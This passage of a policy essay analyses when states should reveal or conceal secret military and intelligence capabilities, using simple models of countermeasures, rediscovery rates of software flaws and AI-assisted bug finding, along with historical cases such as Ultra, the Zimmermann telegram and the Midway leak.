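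Copying is often harder than it looks. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that a country can't easily imitate the most advanced weapons. *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, a 2019 column in The Diplomat, finds their case strong for systems that draw on a wide range of industries, but less clearly so for simpler technology. A stolen blueprint for a modern submarine is of limited use to a country without the shipyards, suppliers and experienced engineers to build it. Copying software requires far less industrial capacity. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that rivals can extract much of what a leading AI model has learned using only its publicly released version.

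Part of the obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn on the job and rarely write down. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI may lower this barrier by guiding less experienced staff through the steps of making a nuclear weapon. They also cite a more sceptical view that states will struggle, as they have in the past, to fit new technology into their nuclear programs.

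Their article contains a simple model of whether a state could build a bomb unseen. It subtracts the ability of other countries to detect a secret program, *D*, from the ability of the state to hide one, *P*:

relative advantage = *P* − *D*

Allison and Herzog start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, a difference of −30, which puts the detectors well ahead. They chose these numbers to reflect expert opinion and did not measure them, so the growth rates are more informative. Commercial demand improves AI quickly and fairly steadily, whereas detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991. A rival that can't copy a capability today may therefore be able to in a few years, possibly before anyone notices.

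### Making the estimate

An owner can begin by listing everything the rival might do to reduce the capability's effect. The rival could make the obvious response and repair the weakness, but it might also move out of reach, as the Soviet submarines did, or avoid the capability altogether. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this last option "designing around" a defence. LaMonica's example for CSDS is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications on the German border. The Germans knew a great deal about it, including that it stopped at Belgium, so in 1940 they sent their main attack around it. LaMonica also reports that Vicki Bier, an expert in risk analysis, advises revealing the general strength of a defence but not where its gaps are.

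For each countermeasure on the list, the owner estimates what it would cost the rival, how long it would take and how much of the capability's effect it would remove. Cost matters mainly because it affects whether the rival will attempt the countermeasure. The owner estimates separately how likely the rival is to copy the capability, because a rival may be good at copying and bad at countering, or the reverse.

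Some simple arithmetic can combine these estimates. Let *v* be what the capability is worth each year beyond the owner's next-best alternative, and *T* the number of years it would stay useful if the owner said nothing. Suppose disclosure adds *q* to the chance that the rival adopts a countermeasure, which would arrive after *d* years and remove a share *k* of the capability's value. Disclosure also adds *p* to the chance of a copy, which would do harm *H*. The owner should reveal the capability if the political gain *G* is large enough:

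*G* > *q* × *k* × *v* × (*T* − *d*) + *p* × *H*

Uniqueness enters through *v*, and responsiveness through *q*, *k* and *d*. The last term is the risk of copying that Allison and Herzog raised.

Suppose a capability is worth 10 a year for ten years. If disclosure adds 0.9 to the chance of a complete countermeasure that takes one year, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 × 10 × 9 = 81 out of 100. If it instead adds 0.8 to the chance of a countermeasure that takes six years and works half the time, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 × 4 = 16. If a substitute could do 70% of the same job, the capability's added value, *v*, would fall to 3 a year and the larger loss from 81 to about 24. If disclosure also adds 0.2 to the chance of a copy that would do harm worth 50, the expected loss rises by 10 in every case.

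Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but an owner can try a pessimistic and an optimistic value for each and see which numbers change the decision. Those are the ones to investigate first.

### A cipher, a submarine and an arsenal

The same estimate gives very different results for a broken cipher, a quiet submarine and a thermonuclear arsenal:

| | Broken cipher | Quiet submarine | Thermonuclear arsenal |
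|---|---|---|---|
| **Main countermeasure** | Change the cipher | Build better sensors and more hunting forces | Destroy the weapons before launch, or intercept them |
| **Cost to the rival** | Usually low | High | Enormous |
| **Delay** | Often short | Years or decades | Decades, if it is possible at all |
| **Completeness** | Total for new messages | Partial | Slight against a large, dispersed force |
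| **Chance of copying** | High if the method gets out | Low without advanced shipyards | Limited mainly by access to nuclear material |
| **Usual choice** | Conceal | Reveal that it is quiet, hide the details | Reveal that it exists, hide the positions |

By 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1988), the Allies could route convoys around groups of German submarines by locating their radio transmitters and reading their messages. If Germany had learned that its messages were readable, it could have changed the cipher quickly, without building new submarines. But when millions of devices use the same cipher, replacing it can take years, as the current move to post-quantum cryptography shows. A new cipher also doesn't protect messages that the code-breaker has already recorded. Copying is a particular danger with code-breaking, because a rival that learns the method can try it on the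 code-breaker's own ciphers.

The owner of a quiet submarine is the one hiding, which reverses the roles in the Cold War case. A rival that learns of the submarine has to get better at listening, because it can't make the submarine louder. Stefanick (2025) notes that all modern navies already develop ways to find and destroy submarines, so learning only that one is quiet gives them little new to work on. A recording of its sounds would help them much more.

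The arsenal comes closest to having no countermeasure, but Long and Green challenge this assumption in an earlier article, which H-Diplo | ISSF's *Article Review 41* describes. They argue that mobile missiles and missile submarines are easier to find than many people think, and that the United States has invested heavily in finding them. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter disagree, arguing that various countermeasures can defeat American surveillance of mobile missiles. Green and Long (2017) reply that in a long arms race the United States could do much better than this suggests. Whether a rival can find the launchers depends little on whether it knows the arsenal exists, so even if Green and Long are right, a state loses little by announcing a large arsenal. A state with only a few launchers should be more careful, because the announcement may start a search that could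 succeed.

### When the rival already suspects, or can't afford to respond

A rival that already suspects a capability may be preparing a countermeasure before the owner says anything. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) examined American officials' public statements about attacking Soviet missile submarines. It concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred that the submarines were targets, and that the Soviets must have expected this long before. The statements showed what the US Navy intended to do, not that it could do it, but they make it likely that the Soviets were working on countermeasures before the more open testimony of the 1980s.

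In such a case, the owner should count only the harm that disclosure adds. In the invented example, suppose the rival has a 0.6 chance of adopting the one-year countermeasure anyway, and disclosure would raise this to 0.9. Then *q* is 0.3, and the expected loss is 27 instead of 81. The political gain is likely to be smaller too, since the news will surprise the rival less. Still, confirming a rival's suspicion can make a difference. A Soviet admiral who could prove that the Americans were able to follow his submarines would have had an easier time getting money for quieter ones than an admiral who merely suspected it.

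The owner may also make the opposite mistake of thinking a rival doesn't know about the capability when it does. After Walker's betrayal, the Americans for a while kept protecting a secret that the Soviets already had. They were getting no political benefit from the tracking and could no longer rely on it in a war.

Owners can easily misjudge whether a rival will pay for a countermeasure, because that depends on how much the rival wants it as well as on the price. The Soviet Air Defence Forces might have resisted paying for new radios, but missile submarines were central to Soviet security, and the Soviet Union eventually built quiet ones.

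A rival that can't afford any countermeasure may attack instead of adapting. In CIMSEC's *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming*, McDevitt recalls the argument over the American plan to sink Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war. Supporters thought the losses would push Moscow to end the war. Opponents feared the Soviets would decide "to use them rather than lose them" and launch their missiles.

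## How long the secret can be expected to last

The loss from disclosure depends heavily on the secret's *shelf life*, *T*, which is the number of years the capability would stay useful if its owner kept it secret. In the invented example, *T* was ten years and the expected loss was 81. If *T* were three years, the same formula would give 0.9 × 1 × 10 × 2 = 18. An owner that overestimates *T* will therefore conceal capabilities it would do better to reveal.

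### How secrets end

A rival can steal a secret, as the Soviets did through John Walker. Stolen secrets can also spread beyond the first thief. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. One of the flaws this exposed made the WannaCry worm possible (Herr, Schneier and Morris 2017, *Taking Stock*). Insiders may also leak a secret to the press or reveal it through carelessness, and the risk grows with the number of people who know it.

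*Rediscovery* happens when a second party finds the same secret independently. A rival may also infer a secret from something the owner did not realize would reveal it, such as a published paper on a related problem or a product that resists an attack not publicly known.

Finally, a rival may fix the weakness by chance. Programmers often rewrite old code to make it faster or tidier, and sometimes remove a flaw they never knew about. Whoever held the secret then loses the capability, even though nobody else learned of the flaw.

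If someone accidentally repairs the flaw that a capability depends on, the owner will usually notice the next time it tries to use the capability. The owner may never learn that the capability was stolen, or that a foreign intelligence service rediscovered it, because whoever did so has good reason to keep quiet.

### The arithmetic of rediscovery

Suppose five rivals are working on the same problem, and each has a 10% chance of finding the secret in any year. Each rival fails with probability 0.9. If their chances are independent, all five fail in a given year with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.59, and they all fail for four years running with probability 0.9<sup>20</sup> = 0.12. In general, if *n* rivals each have a yearly chance *p*, the secret survives *t* years with probability

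(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* × *t*</sup>

| Rivals | Yearly chance for each | Survives one year | Survives four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.59 | 0.12 |

Twenty weak searchers are together more likely to discover a secret than one fairly good searcher. The secret's owners tend to watch their most capable rival, and can miss a crowd of newcomers who each have a small chance of discovering it.

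Other ways of losing a secret reduce its chance of survival further, because the probabilities of surviving each risk are multiplied together. If the owner in the last row also faces a 5% yearly chance of theft or a leak, and a 5% yearly chance that the rival closes the weakness by accident, the secret survives one year with probability 0.53 and four years with probability 0.08.

This calculation is weakest in assuming that rivals succeed or fail independently. They read the same journals, hire from the same universities and use similar tools, so when one of them cannot solve a problem, the others often can't either. Suppose that half of all secrets are easy, with each rival having a 20% chance of finding them each year, and half are so hard that nobody will find them. The average chance is still 10%, but a secret now has a 0.51 chance of lasting four years instead of 0.12. If the average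 is right, the simple formula therefore underestimates the chance that a secret will last. A secret that has survived several years is also more likely to be one of the hard ones.

The owner of a newly found secret can instead overestimate how long it will last, because whatever helped the owner find it may also have helped its rivals. The Heartbleed flaw had been in OpenSSL, the encryption software that much of the web relied on, for years before a Google engineer and researchers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014. Nobody could have predicted this from the years in which the flaw went unreported.

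An owner should therefore ask how it found the secret. If it relied on equipment or data that no rival has, past rates of rediscovery may give a reasonable estimate of how long the secret will last. If it used a new tool that anyone can buy, those rates are probably much too low.

### Three secrets and their dates

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without sharing a secret key in advance, as they previously had to. Each person publishes a key that others use to lock messages to them, and keeps the unlocking key private. Ivezic (2026), a consultant on quantum security, recounts the history in *The Coming CRQC Blackout*. James Ellis conceived the idea at GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, around 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another shortly afterwards.

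American academics, who knew nothing of this, published the idea in 1976 and a method essentially the same as Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ acknowledged its own work only in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. The agency kept Cocks's method classified for 24 years but had it to itself for about four. For the other twenty, it was mostly concealing that it had been first. An owner that measures a secret's shelf life by how long its files stay closed will greatly overestimate it.

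Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer. This technique attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ slightly and studying how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. By Ivezic's account, IBM researchers discovered it in 1974 while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the American government's standard cipher. They strengthened the cipher's substitution tables against the attack and, at the NSA's request, told nobody. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique in the late 1980s. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that IBM had known about it all along.

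The secret therefore lasted about fifteen years, even though an important clue, the DES tables, was public throughout. Biham and Shamir noticed that DES resisted their attack surprisingly well, while slightly altered versions did not, which suggested that the designers had known about the attack. But this resistance was much easier to notice once someone knew how the attack worked.

Physicists began to keep quiet about nuclear fission only after they had published the basic facts. Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner explained in *Nature* in February 1939 how a uranium nucleus splits. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Aaronson recalls in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that they sent this result only through military channels. American physicists also agreed that year to hold fission papers back from their journals.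 Secrecy could still conceal how small a bomb might be, but the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the gap it left in the journals.

Spies revealed the more valuable secret, the bomb's design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Soviet physicists would probably have built a bomb without Fuchs, but later. Only a handful of people at GCHQ knew about Cocks's method, whereas the wartime bomb project employed many thousands. A secret shared that widely can be stolen long before a rival discovers it independently.

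These cases can't be used to estimate a typical rate. They are famous because someone eventually found or stole the secret and someone later admitted to having had it. The histories leave out secrets that nobody has yet rediscovered.

### What the counts of software flaws show

Undisclosed software flaws allow a better estimate, because there are thousands of them and many have dates. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study, uses records of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and the flaws behind them, spanning 2002 to 2016. Ablon, the lead author, presents the results in slides with the same title. The records came from a private group that the researchers treat as a stand-in for a national intelligence agency.

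The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws that were still secret in the median year, 0.87% in the median 90-day period, and 40% over the whole fourteen years.

A constant loss of 5.7% a year would give an average life of about 17 years, far more than 6.9. Part of the difference is probably because 5.7% is a median, which gives no extra weight to years in which many flaws came out at once. The survival figures are a better starting point than the 5.7% rate for planning how long a flaw will last.

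The researchers also found no feature that reliably identified long-lived flaws, probably because they had too few cases. Ablon therefore advises attackers to hold several flaws for each piece of software and to rely on any one of them only for short-term operations. The average life comes from a single collection of flaws, which Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes as small and "potentially idiosyncratic".

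Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, that people had reported to four software projects. Overall, a second party reported the same flaw in 12.7% of cases.

| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaws studied** | 207, held by one private group | 2,679, reported to four projects |
| **What counts as rediscovery** | An outsider makes the flaw public | A second party reports it, usually before the fix is out |
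| **Rate** | 5.7% a year | Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14.0%, Android 21.9%, OpenSSL 3.5% |
| **Main weakness** | Small and private data | Includes flaws that no spy agency would want |

The OpenSSL figure rests on only two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the project's records do not list Heartbleed as a duplicate, although two parties found it. In the first version of the paper, Herr and colleagues counted some duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated. Removing these lowered the Chrome figure by about three percentage points.

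The gap between the studies matters for a decision because a flaw has a 79% chance of going four years without being rediscovered at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, but a 37% chance at Android's 21.9%. RAND's rate is probably closer for an intelligence agency's collection, since the private group chose flaws it could use in operations and presumably kept many that were hard to find. Flaws that are easy to find are rediscovered more often. Bugcrowd, a firm that pays outsiders to look for flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its most serious category had a rediscovery rate of 16.9%, against 28.1% for the next one down.

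Neither study could count flaws that two intelligence agencies had each found and kept secret. Lawfare makes this point about RAND's work, which measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry mainly about adversaries who find flaws and say nothing. The Shadow Brokers' leak offers a rare look at a real agency's collection. Someone else had already found one of five serious flaws in it (20%), but that sample is too small to support any conclusion.

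### What AI has done to rediscovery

Both studies describe a period when finding a serious flaw took scarce human skill, but AI systems can now do much of this work unaided. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counts 89,749 public records of software flaws that appeared between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among the records that name a finder, there were 10,326 different finders, 2.6 times as many as a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never received one before. Both *n* and *p* in the formula have probably risen.

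Where the age of the faulty code is known, finders also reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in the summer and autumn of 2026 as in 2025. This makes RAND's 6.9-year average a less reliable guide, because flaws that survive for a decade make that average so long. Age data exist for most flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but for only 2 to 3% of flaws in other software. Few records show whether AI was involved, so the size of its effect remains uncertain.

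Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior Linux kernel developer, wrote on a security mailing list in April that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to fix it. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the same discussion that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws more than once. This is a rough personal estimate, but it is well above any of the rediscovery rates that Herr and colleagues found.

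The Linux kernel project has changed its rules as a result. *Security bugs*, part of the kernel documentation, instructs anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, blamed the duplication on "different people finding the same things with the same tools" in a message reproduced by GamingOnLinux (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered cryptographic weaknesses, which suggests that the problem extends beyond ordinary software.

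Different AI models don't find exactly the same flaws, however. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models could find real flaws that AI had discovered before. Together they found most of them, but no single run found nearly as many. Repeating the search helped, and dividing the repeats among different models helped more, because the models didn't all miss the same flaws. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in the programming languages JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the eleven that every model missed were in C. The test also gave the models the faulty files, which makes the task easier than searching a whole program. An owner therefore can't assume a flaw will stay secret just because one model missed it, but a subtle flaw in a large C program may still go unfound for a good while.

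The most dangerous second finder is one who attacks. Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and someone tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Yet they did not find that the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first known attacks had generally shortened. Attackers may be slower than defenders to use the new tools, or better at hiding that they use them.

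The software's own maker may now be the most likely to discover a flaw that a state is keeping secret. Records of flaws that vendors and projects issued for their own products rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those from third parties rose 1.6 times. Exclusive access to an AI model also gives a state little extra time, because freely downloadable models reach the scores of restricted ones on security benchmarks about eight months later. Nobody appears to have repeated RAND's study with a secret collection from 2026, so there is no new yearly rate to put into the formula. The old rate is best treated as a lower limit for any flaw that a widely available AI model could find.

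### That it can be done, and how

Keeping a method secret often includes hiding the fact that it exists. If rivals learn that it exists, they can quickly work out the method too. A rival that doubts whether something is possible will spend little on it and give up early. Once it knows that someone has succeeded, it can justify the expense and keeps pursuing lines of work it would otherwise have abandoned as hopeless.

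News of a success often narrows the search as well. Once people hear that a particular program contains a serious flaw, they know where to look. Performance figures are even more useful, because a rival can check its own attempts against them. Google published the performance of some quantum circuits but withheld the circuits themselves, and an outside researcher reconstructed them in 63 days. IBM similarly could not safely publish its rules for designing the DES tables, since a skilled reader might have worked back from them to the attack.

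A method can be hard to find even when people know it is possible. After Ellis showed in principle that public-key cryptography could work, GCHQ still took about three years to find a practical method. But announcing that a method exists can make it less likely to stay secret. If five rivals each have a 2% yearly chance of finding a method, it has a 0.67 chance of staying secret for four years. If the announcement raises each rival's yearly chance to 10%, the chance of secrecy falls to 0.12.

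Learning a secret helps a rival least when ideas are not the main obstacle. After the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, and Klaus Fuchs had already told the Soviets how to build one. The Soviets still needed four years, largely because they had to build the reactors and plants to produce the plutonium.

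## When to use a secret, and how to use it without giving it away

An owner that expects a secret to last only a few more years has a reason to use it soon. But using it may expose it sooner, because a rival that suffers an unexplained loss will look for the cause. The owner has to decide whether to risk the secret now or keep it for an occasion that may matter more. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) found the same problem in broken codes, double agents, spies and new weapons.

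Axelrod illustrates the choice of when to use a secret with a dice game in which waiting for a good roll costs money. On average, a player who accepts any roll wins $7, one who waits for at least a three wins $8.25, and one who insists on a six loses $3.

### The rule for when to use it

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this idea into a formula for computer intrusions. It uses four quantities:

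- **Stakes (*s*)** are what the owner would gain by using the secret now. The owner knows this year's stakes, but for later years it knows only how likely high and low stakes are.
- **Persistence (*P*)** is the chance that a secret the owner leaves unused will still work next year.
- **Stealth (*S*)** is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- **The discount factor (*w*)** is what a gain next year is worth today. If *w* is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.

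Let *V* be the average value of holding a working secret at the start of a year, before the owner knows that year's stakes. An owner that uses the secret gets the stakes plus a chance of still having it next year, worth *s* + *wSV* in total. An owner that waits gets only the better chance of still having it, worth *wPV*. Using it is therefore the better choice when

*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is the threshold, *T*. It is the expected cost of the extra risk that comes with using the secret.

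To find *V*, suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They exceed the threshold with probability 1 − *T*, and when they do, they exceed it by (1 − *T*)/2 on average. The secret is worth what the owner would get by always waiting, plus this occasional gain:

*V* = *wPV* + (1 − *T*)²/2

If *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.3, solving the two equations together gives a *V* of about 0.82 and a threshold of about 0.44. The owner should use the secret in a year when the stakes are 0.5, but not in a year when they are 0.4. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

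| Situation | *P* | *S* | Value of the secret | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Use almost always exposes it | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| It lasts longer if unused | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| It may soon be lost anyway | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| A good cover story protects it | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.83 | 0.17 |

Persistence and stealth both make a secret more valuable, but they have opposite effects on when to use it. If a secret is persistent, its owner can wait for a more important occasion. If it is stealthy, the owner can use it on smaller occasions, because it will probably still be usable afterward.

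Axelrod and Iliev assumed that software flaws had a persistence close to 1, because other people had rediscovered only 3 to 5% of the flaws in two web browsers over three years. Later studies found higher rates of rediscovery, and AI has probably raised the rate further. Axelrod and Iliev did predict that a growing market for undisclosed flaws would lower their persistence and lead their owners to use them sooner.

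The owner of a secret should also be more selective when a few events matter far more than the rest. Suppose a secret has the same *P*, *S* and *w* as in the starting example, and the roll of a die sets its payoff. If the faces pay 1 to 6, the owner should use the secret on a 3 or higher. If they pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner should use it only on a 16 or 32. International politics is more like the second die, because a few events have much higher stakes than the others. A thief with stolen card numbers has no reason to wait, because the stakes are roughly the same every day.

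A quiet period is therefore poor evidence of safety. A rival that has broken your codes may be saving the advantage for a crisis. Axelrod warns that leaders tend to be overconfident in predicting an opponent just when the stakes become high.

### How well the rule fits real cases

Axelrod and Iliev compare the rule with four events. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant, fits it well. It needed four undisclosed flaws to work at the same time, so its persistence was probably low. If each flaw had a 0.9 chance of lasting a year, all four would last with probability 0.66. Stuxnet was designed to be stealthy. It damaged centrifuges gradually and hid the changes in speed from the control panel, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high, because delaying Iran was worth most before it had enough enriched uranium for a weapon. All three conditions favored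 using Stuxnet early, as the attackers did.

Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it quickly and cleaned up within four days. An owner should normally save a weapon this easy to detect. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the timing to high stakes, since Iran presumably wanted to show quickly that it was not passive after Stuxnet. They find Chinese industrial espionage harder to explain, because China used its methods when little was at stake. China may have expected its targets to fix their weaknesses soon, or expected some of them to take years to notice the spying.

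These cases are weak tests of the rule because nobody measured the stakes, persistence or stealth beforehand, and an analyst who estimates all three afterwards can make almost any timing look rational.

Axelrod and Iliev call only one of the four decisions a mistake: China's use of its control over rare earths, which was not a secret. Rare earths are materials needed to make electronics and cars, and China controlled 97% of world exports. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, and China stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved this power for something more important. But when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, factories abroad still ran short, so China had kept more of this power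 than they expected.

The rule has other limits. The authors consider the gains hardest to estimate because they include indirect effects. For example, Stuxnet's code escaped from the plant, which alerted other countries to the danger and weakened the norm against industrial sabotage. Axelrod also assumes that the stakes don't depend on the owner's decision, but using a secret weapon in a crisis could turn it into a war. In both papers only one side chooses, whereas a real rival may have secrets of its own to use first.

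Code-breaking needs a further adjustment, because a code-breaker benefits from reading messages even when it does nothing the rival could notice. "Using" the secret here means taking visible action. If quiet reading is worth 0.1 a year in the starting example, the value of the secret rises from 0.82 to 1.04 and the threshold from 0.44 to 0.56. This helps explain why intelligence agencies are so reluctant to let anyone act on decoded messages.

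The formula also treats stealth as fixed, although owners can often improve it. Raising *S* from 0.3 to 0.8 more than doubles the value of the secret in the example. Wartime code-breaking agencies put much of their work into improving stealth.

### How Britain protected Ultra

*The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) defines Ultra as the codename for what the Allies learned by decrypting the more important enemy ciphers. Britain tried to control who saw the decrypts and what they did with them, to keep Germany from changing those ciphers.

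At first the British disguised decrypts as reports from an invented spy called Boniface. Later, special liaison units at the main headquarters received the messages, showed them to a short list of senior officers and destroyed them. Those officers were not to act on Ultra unless the enemy could explain the action in some other way. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, for example, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft where the crews would see it, so that the convoy's commander could report that an aircraft had found him.

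Cover stories were not always enough. In the summer of 1941 the Royal Navy used decrypts to hunt the supply ships that supported German raiders in the Atlantic. The Admiralty chose to spare two of them, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, because sinking every ship would have looked suspicious. British warships then came across both by chance. The Germans investigated the losses, as the Admiralty had feared, but decided that their cipher was still secure.

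The best-known story about protecting Ultra is probably false. German bombers devastated Coventry on the night of November 14, 1940. According to the story, Winston Churchill knew from Ultra that the raid was coming but left the city undefended so that Germany would not suspect its ciphers were broken. *Myth* (McIver, 2002) traces the story to books by F. W. Winterbotham, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson. Winterbotham had supervised the liaison units, so readers had some reason to trust him.

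The records do not support Winterbotham. According to an account from the International Churchill Society, R. V. Jones, the Air Ministry's scientific intelligence specialist, received a decrypt on November 12 indicating a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham. But nothing in it connected these cities with "Moonlight Sonata", the German codename for the large operation the British were expecting, and on the morning before the raid the Air Ministry still thought the target was London. Winterbotham said he had telephoned Downing Street with the warning that afternoon. Jones, who received copies of the same decrypts, said no such message existed. Axelrod noted in 1979 that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn had already rejected Winterbotham's claim.

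The story also exaggerates the choice Churchill would have faced. The bombers followed radio beams, which the British could try to jam. Historic Coventry, a local history site, points out that British aircraft could detect the beams by flying through them, and that the Germans knew this. Jamming would therefore not have revealed that anyone had read a message. An owner should check whether its rival could explain its actions some other way before concluding that it must choose between keeping its secret and protecting people.

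### How a second copy hid the break in 1917

In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the First World War. Mexico would get back Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Britain badly wanted the Americans to join the war, and its naval code-breakers, known as Room 40, could read most of the telegram.

*The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the NSA journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, describes three problems with showing the telegram to Washington. The Germans might learn of Room 40. The Americans might learn that Britain was reading their own diplomatic traffic, since Germany had sent the message over an American diplomatic channel. And the gaps in the British text might make it look like a forgery.

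Admiral Reginald Hall, the head of British naval intelligence, solved all three problems by finding another copy. Berlin had sent the telegram to its embassy in Washington in a new code, 0075. The embassy in Mexico did not have that code, so the Washington embassy forwarded the message in an older one, 13040, which Room 40 could read almost completely. Hall obtained the forwarded version through a contact in the Mexico City telegraph office. It filled the gaps, and because it had a new date and heading, anyone comparing the texts would think the leak had happened in the Americas. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001* adds that Britain was prepared to "sacrifice" the older code.

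Britain still waited more than two weeks, hoping that German submarine attacks would bring the Americans into the war without the telegram. When they did not, Britain gave the text to the American ambassador. The US government then found the coded message in the files of Western Union's Washington office and sent it to London, where an American official decoded it with keys from Room 40. President Wilson could truthfully say that his own people had obtained and decoded it. American officials said publicly that they could not reveal more without endangering lives.

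The German investigators' report of April 4, 1917 shows how well this worked. They reasoned that the Americans couldn't have known the new code, because the published text carried the date the message left Washington, not the date it left Berlin. They thought it unlikely that anyone had solved the older code, partly because the published text had no gaps. They found weak security at the Washington embassy, including a lock whose combination had not changed since 1902. They decided that a traitor was the most probable explanation, and the American remark about endangered lives strengthened that belief.

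Under the rule, the stakes were close to the highest Britain would ever face. The second copy also helped hide Britain's best source by exposing a less valuable one. But the disguise may not have worked for long. According to NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), an internal paper, German diplomats arrived at the Paris Peace Conference after the war with ciphers Britain could not break, and people attributed the change to publicity about the telegram.

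The same paper describes a later, more careless disclosure. In 1925 Hall, by then retired, let an American lawyer copy 264 decrypts from a file of more than 10,000. The lawyer wanted to prove that Germany had sabotaged American factories and depots, and in 1927 his evidence reached the German government. Within weeks, the paper argues, Germany began urgent work on stronger ciphers, including the military version of the Enigma machine. This probably overstates the decrypts' influence. Churchill had already described the capture of a German naval codebook in *The World Crisis* in 1923, so Germany had earlier reasons to improve its ciphers.

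### What the Chicago Tribune printed about Midway

In June 1942 the US Navy sank four Japanese aircraft carriers near Midway Island, largely because it had read Japanese naval messages and knew of the attack in advance. On June 7 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a story headlined "Navy Had Word of Jap Plan to Strike at Sea". The story named the Japanese ships and attributed the information to naval intelligence.

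Prados (2017) used grand jury records to reconstruct what had happened. Admiral Chester Nimitz had sent his commanders a summary of the Japanese plan on May 31. Stanley Johnston, a *Tribune* reporter, was travelling home on a naval transport with survivors of a sunken carrier, some of whom were helping in the radio room. Johnston first said he had overheard officers discussing the ships, then that he had found a list of them on a table. The *Tribune* story repeated the mistakes in Nimitz's message. An editor in Chicago had added the reference to naval intelligence.

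President Roosevelt and the navy secretary wanted action against those responsible, and in August the attorney general announced a grand jury. But a trial would have kept the story in the newspapers and drawn attention to the fact the navy wanted to hide. Admiral Ernest King refused to let any intelligence officers testify, so the jurors never learned why the article mattered and declined to indict anyone.

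Punishing a leaker can confirm the leak, so King was right to stay silent, but the navy was also lucky. War History Online's *A Chicago Tribune Reporter Revealed the US Had Cracked Japan’s Naval Code* reports that the Japanese never learned their code was broken. An FBI review found that Japanese officials and businessmen in the United States had very limited access to newspapers before they sailed home on June 18. The navy could not have counted on the Japanese missing a story that anyone in Chicago could buy. After such a leak, an owner should assume that the secret will not last as long and be more willing to use it.

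### How Britain lost the Soviet cables

The Government Code and Cypher School, which succeeded Room 40, read Soviet diplomatic messages for most of the 1920s. On May 12, 1927, British police raided the London building that Arcos, a Soviet trading company, shared with the Soviet trade delegation. They were looking for a stolen British military document.

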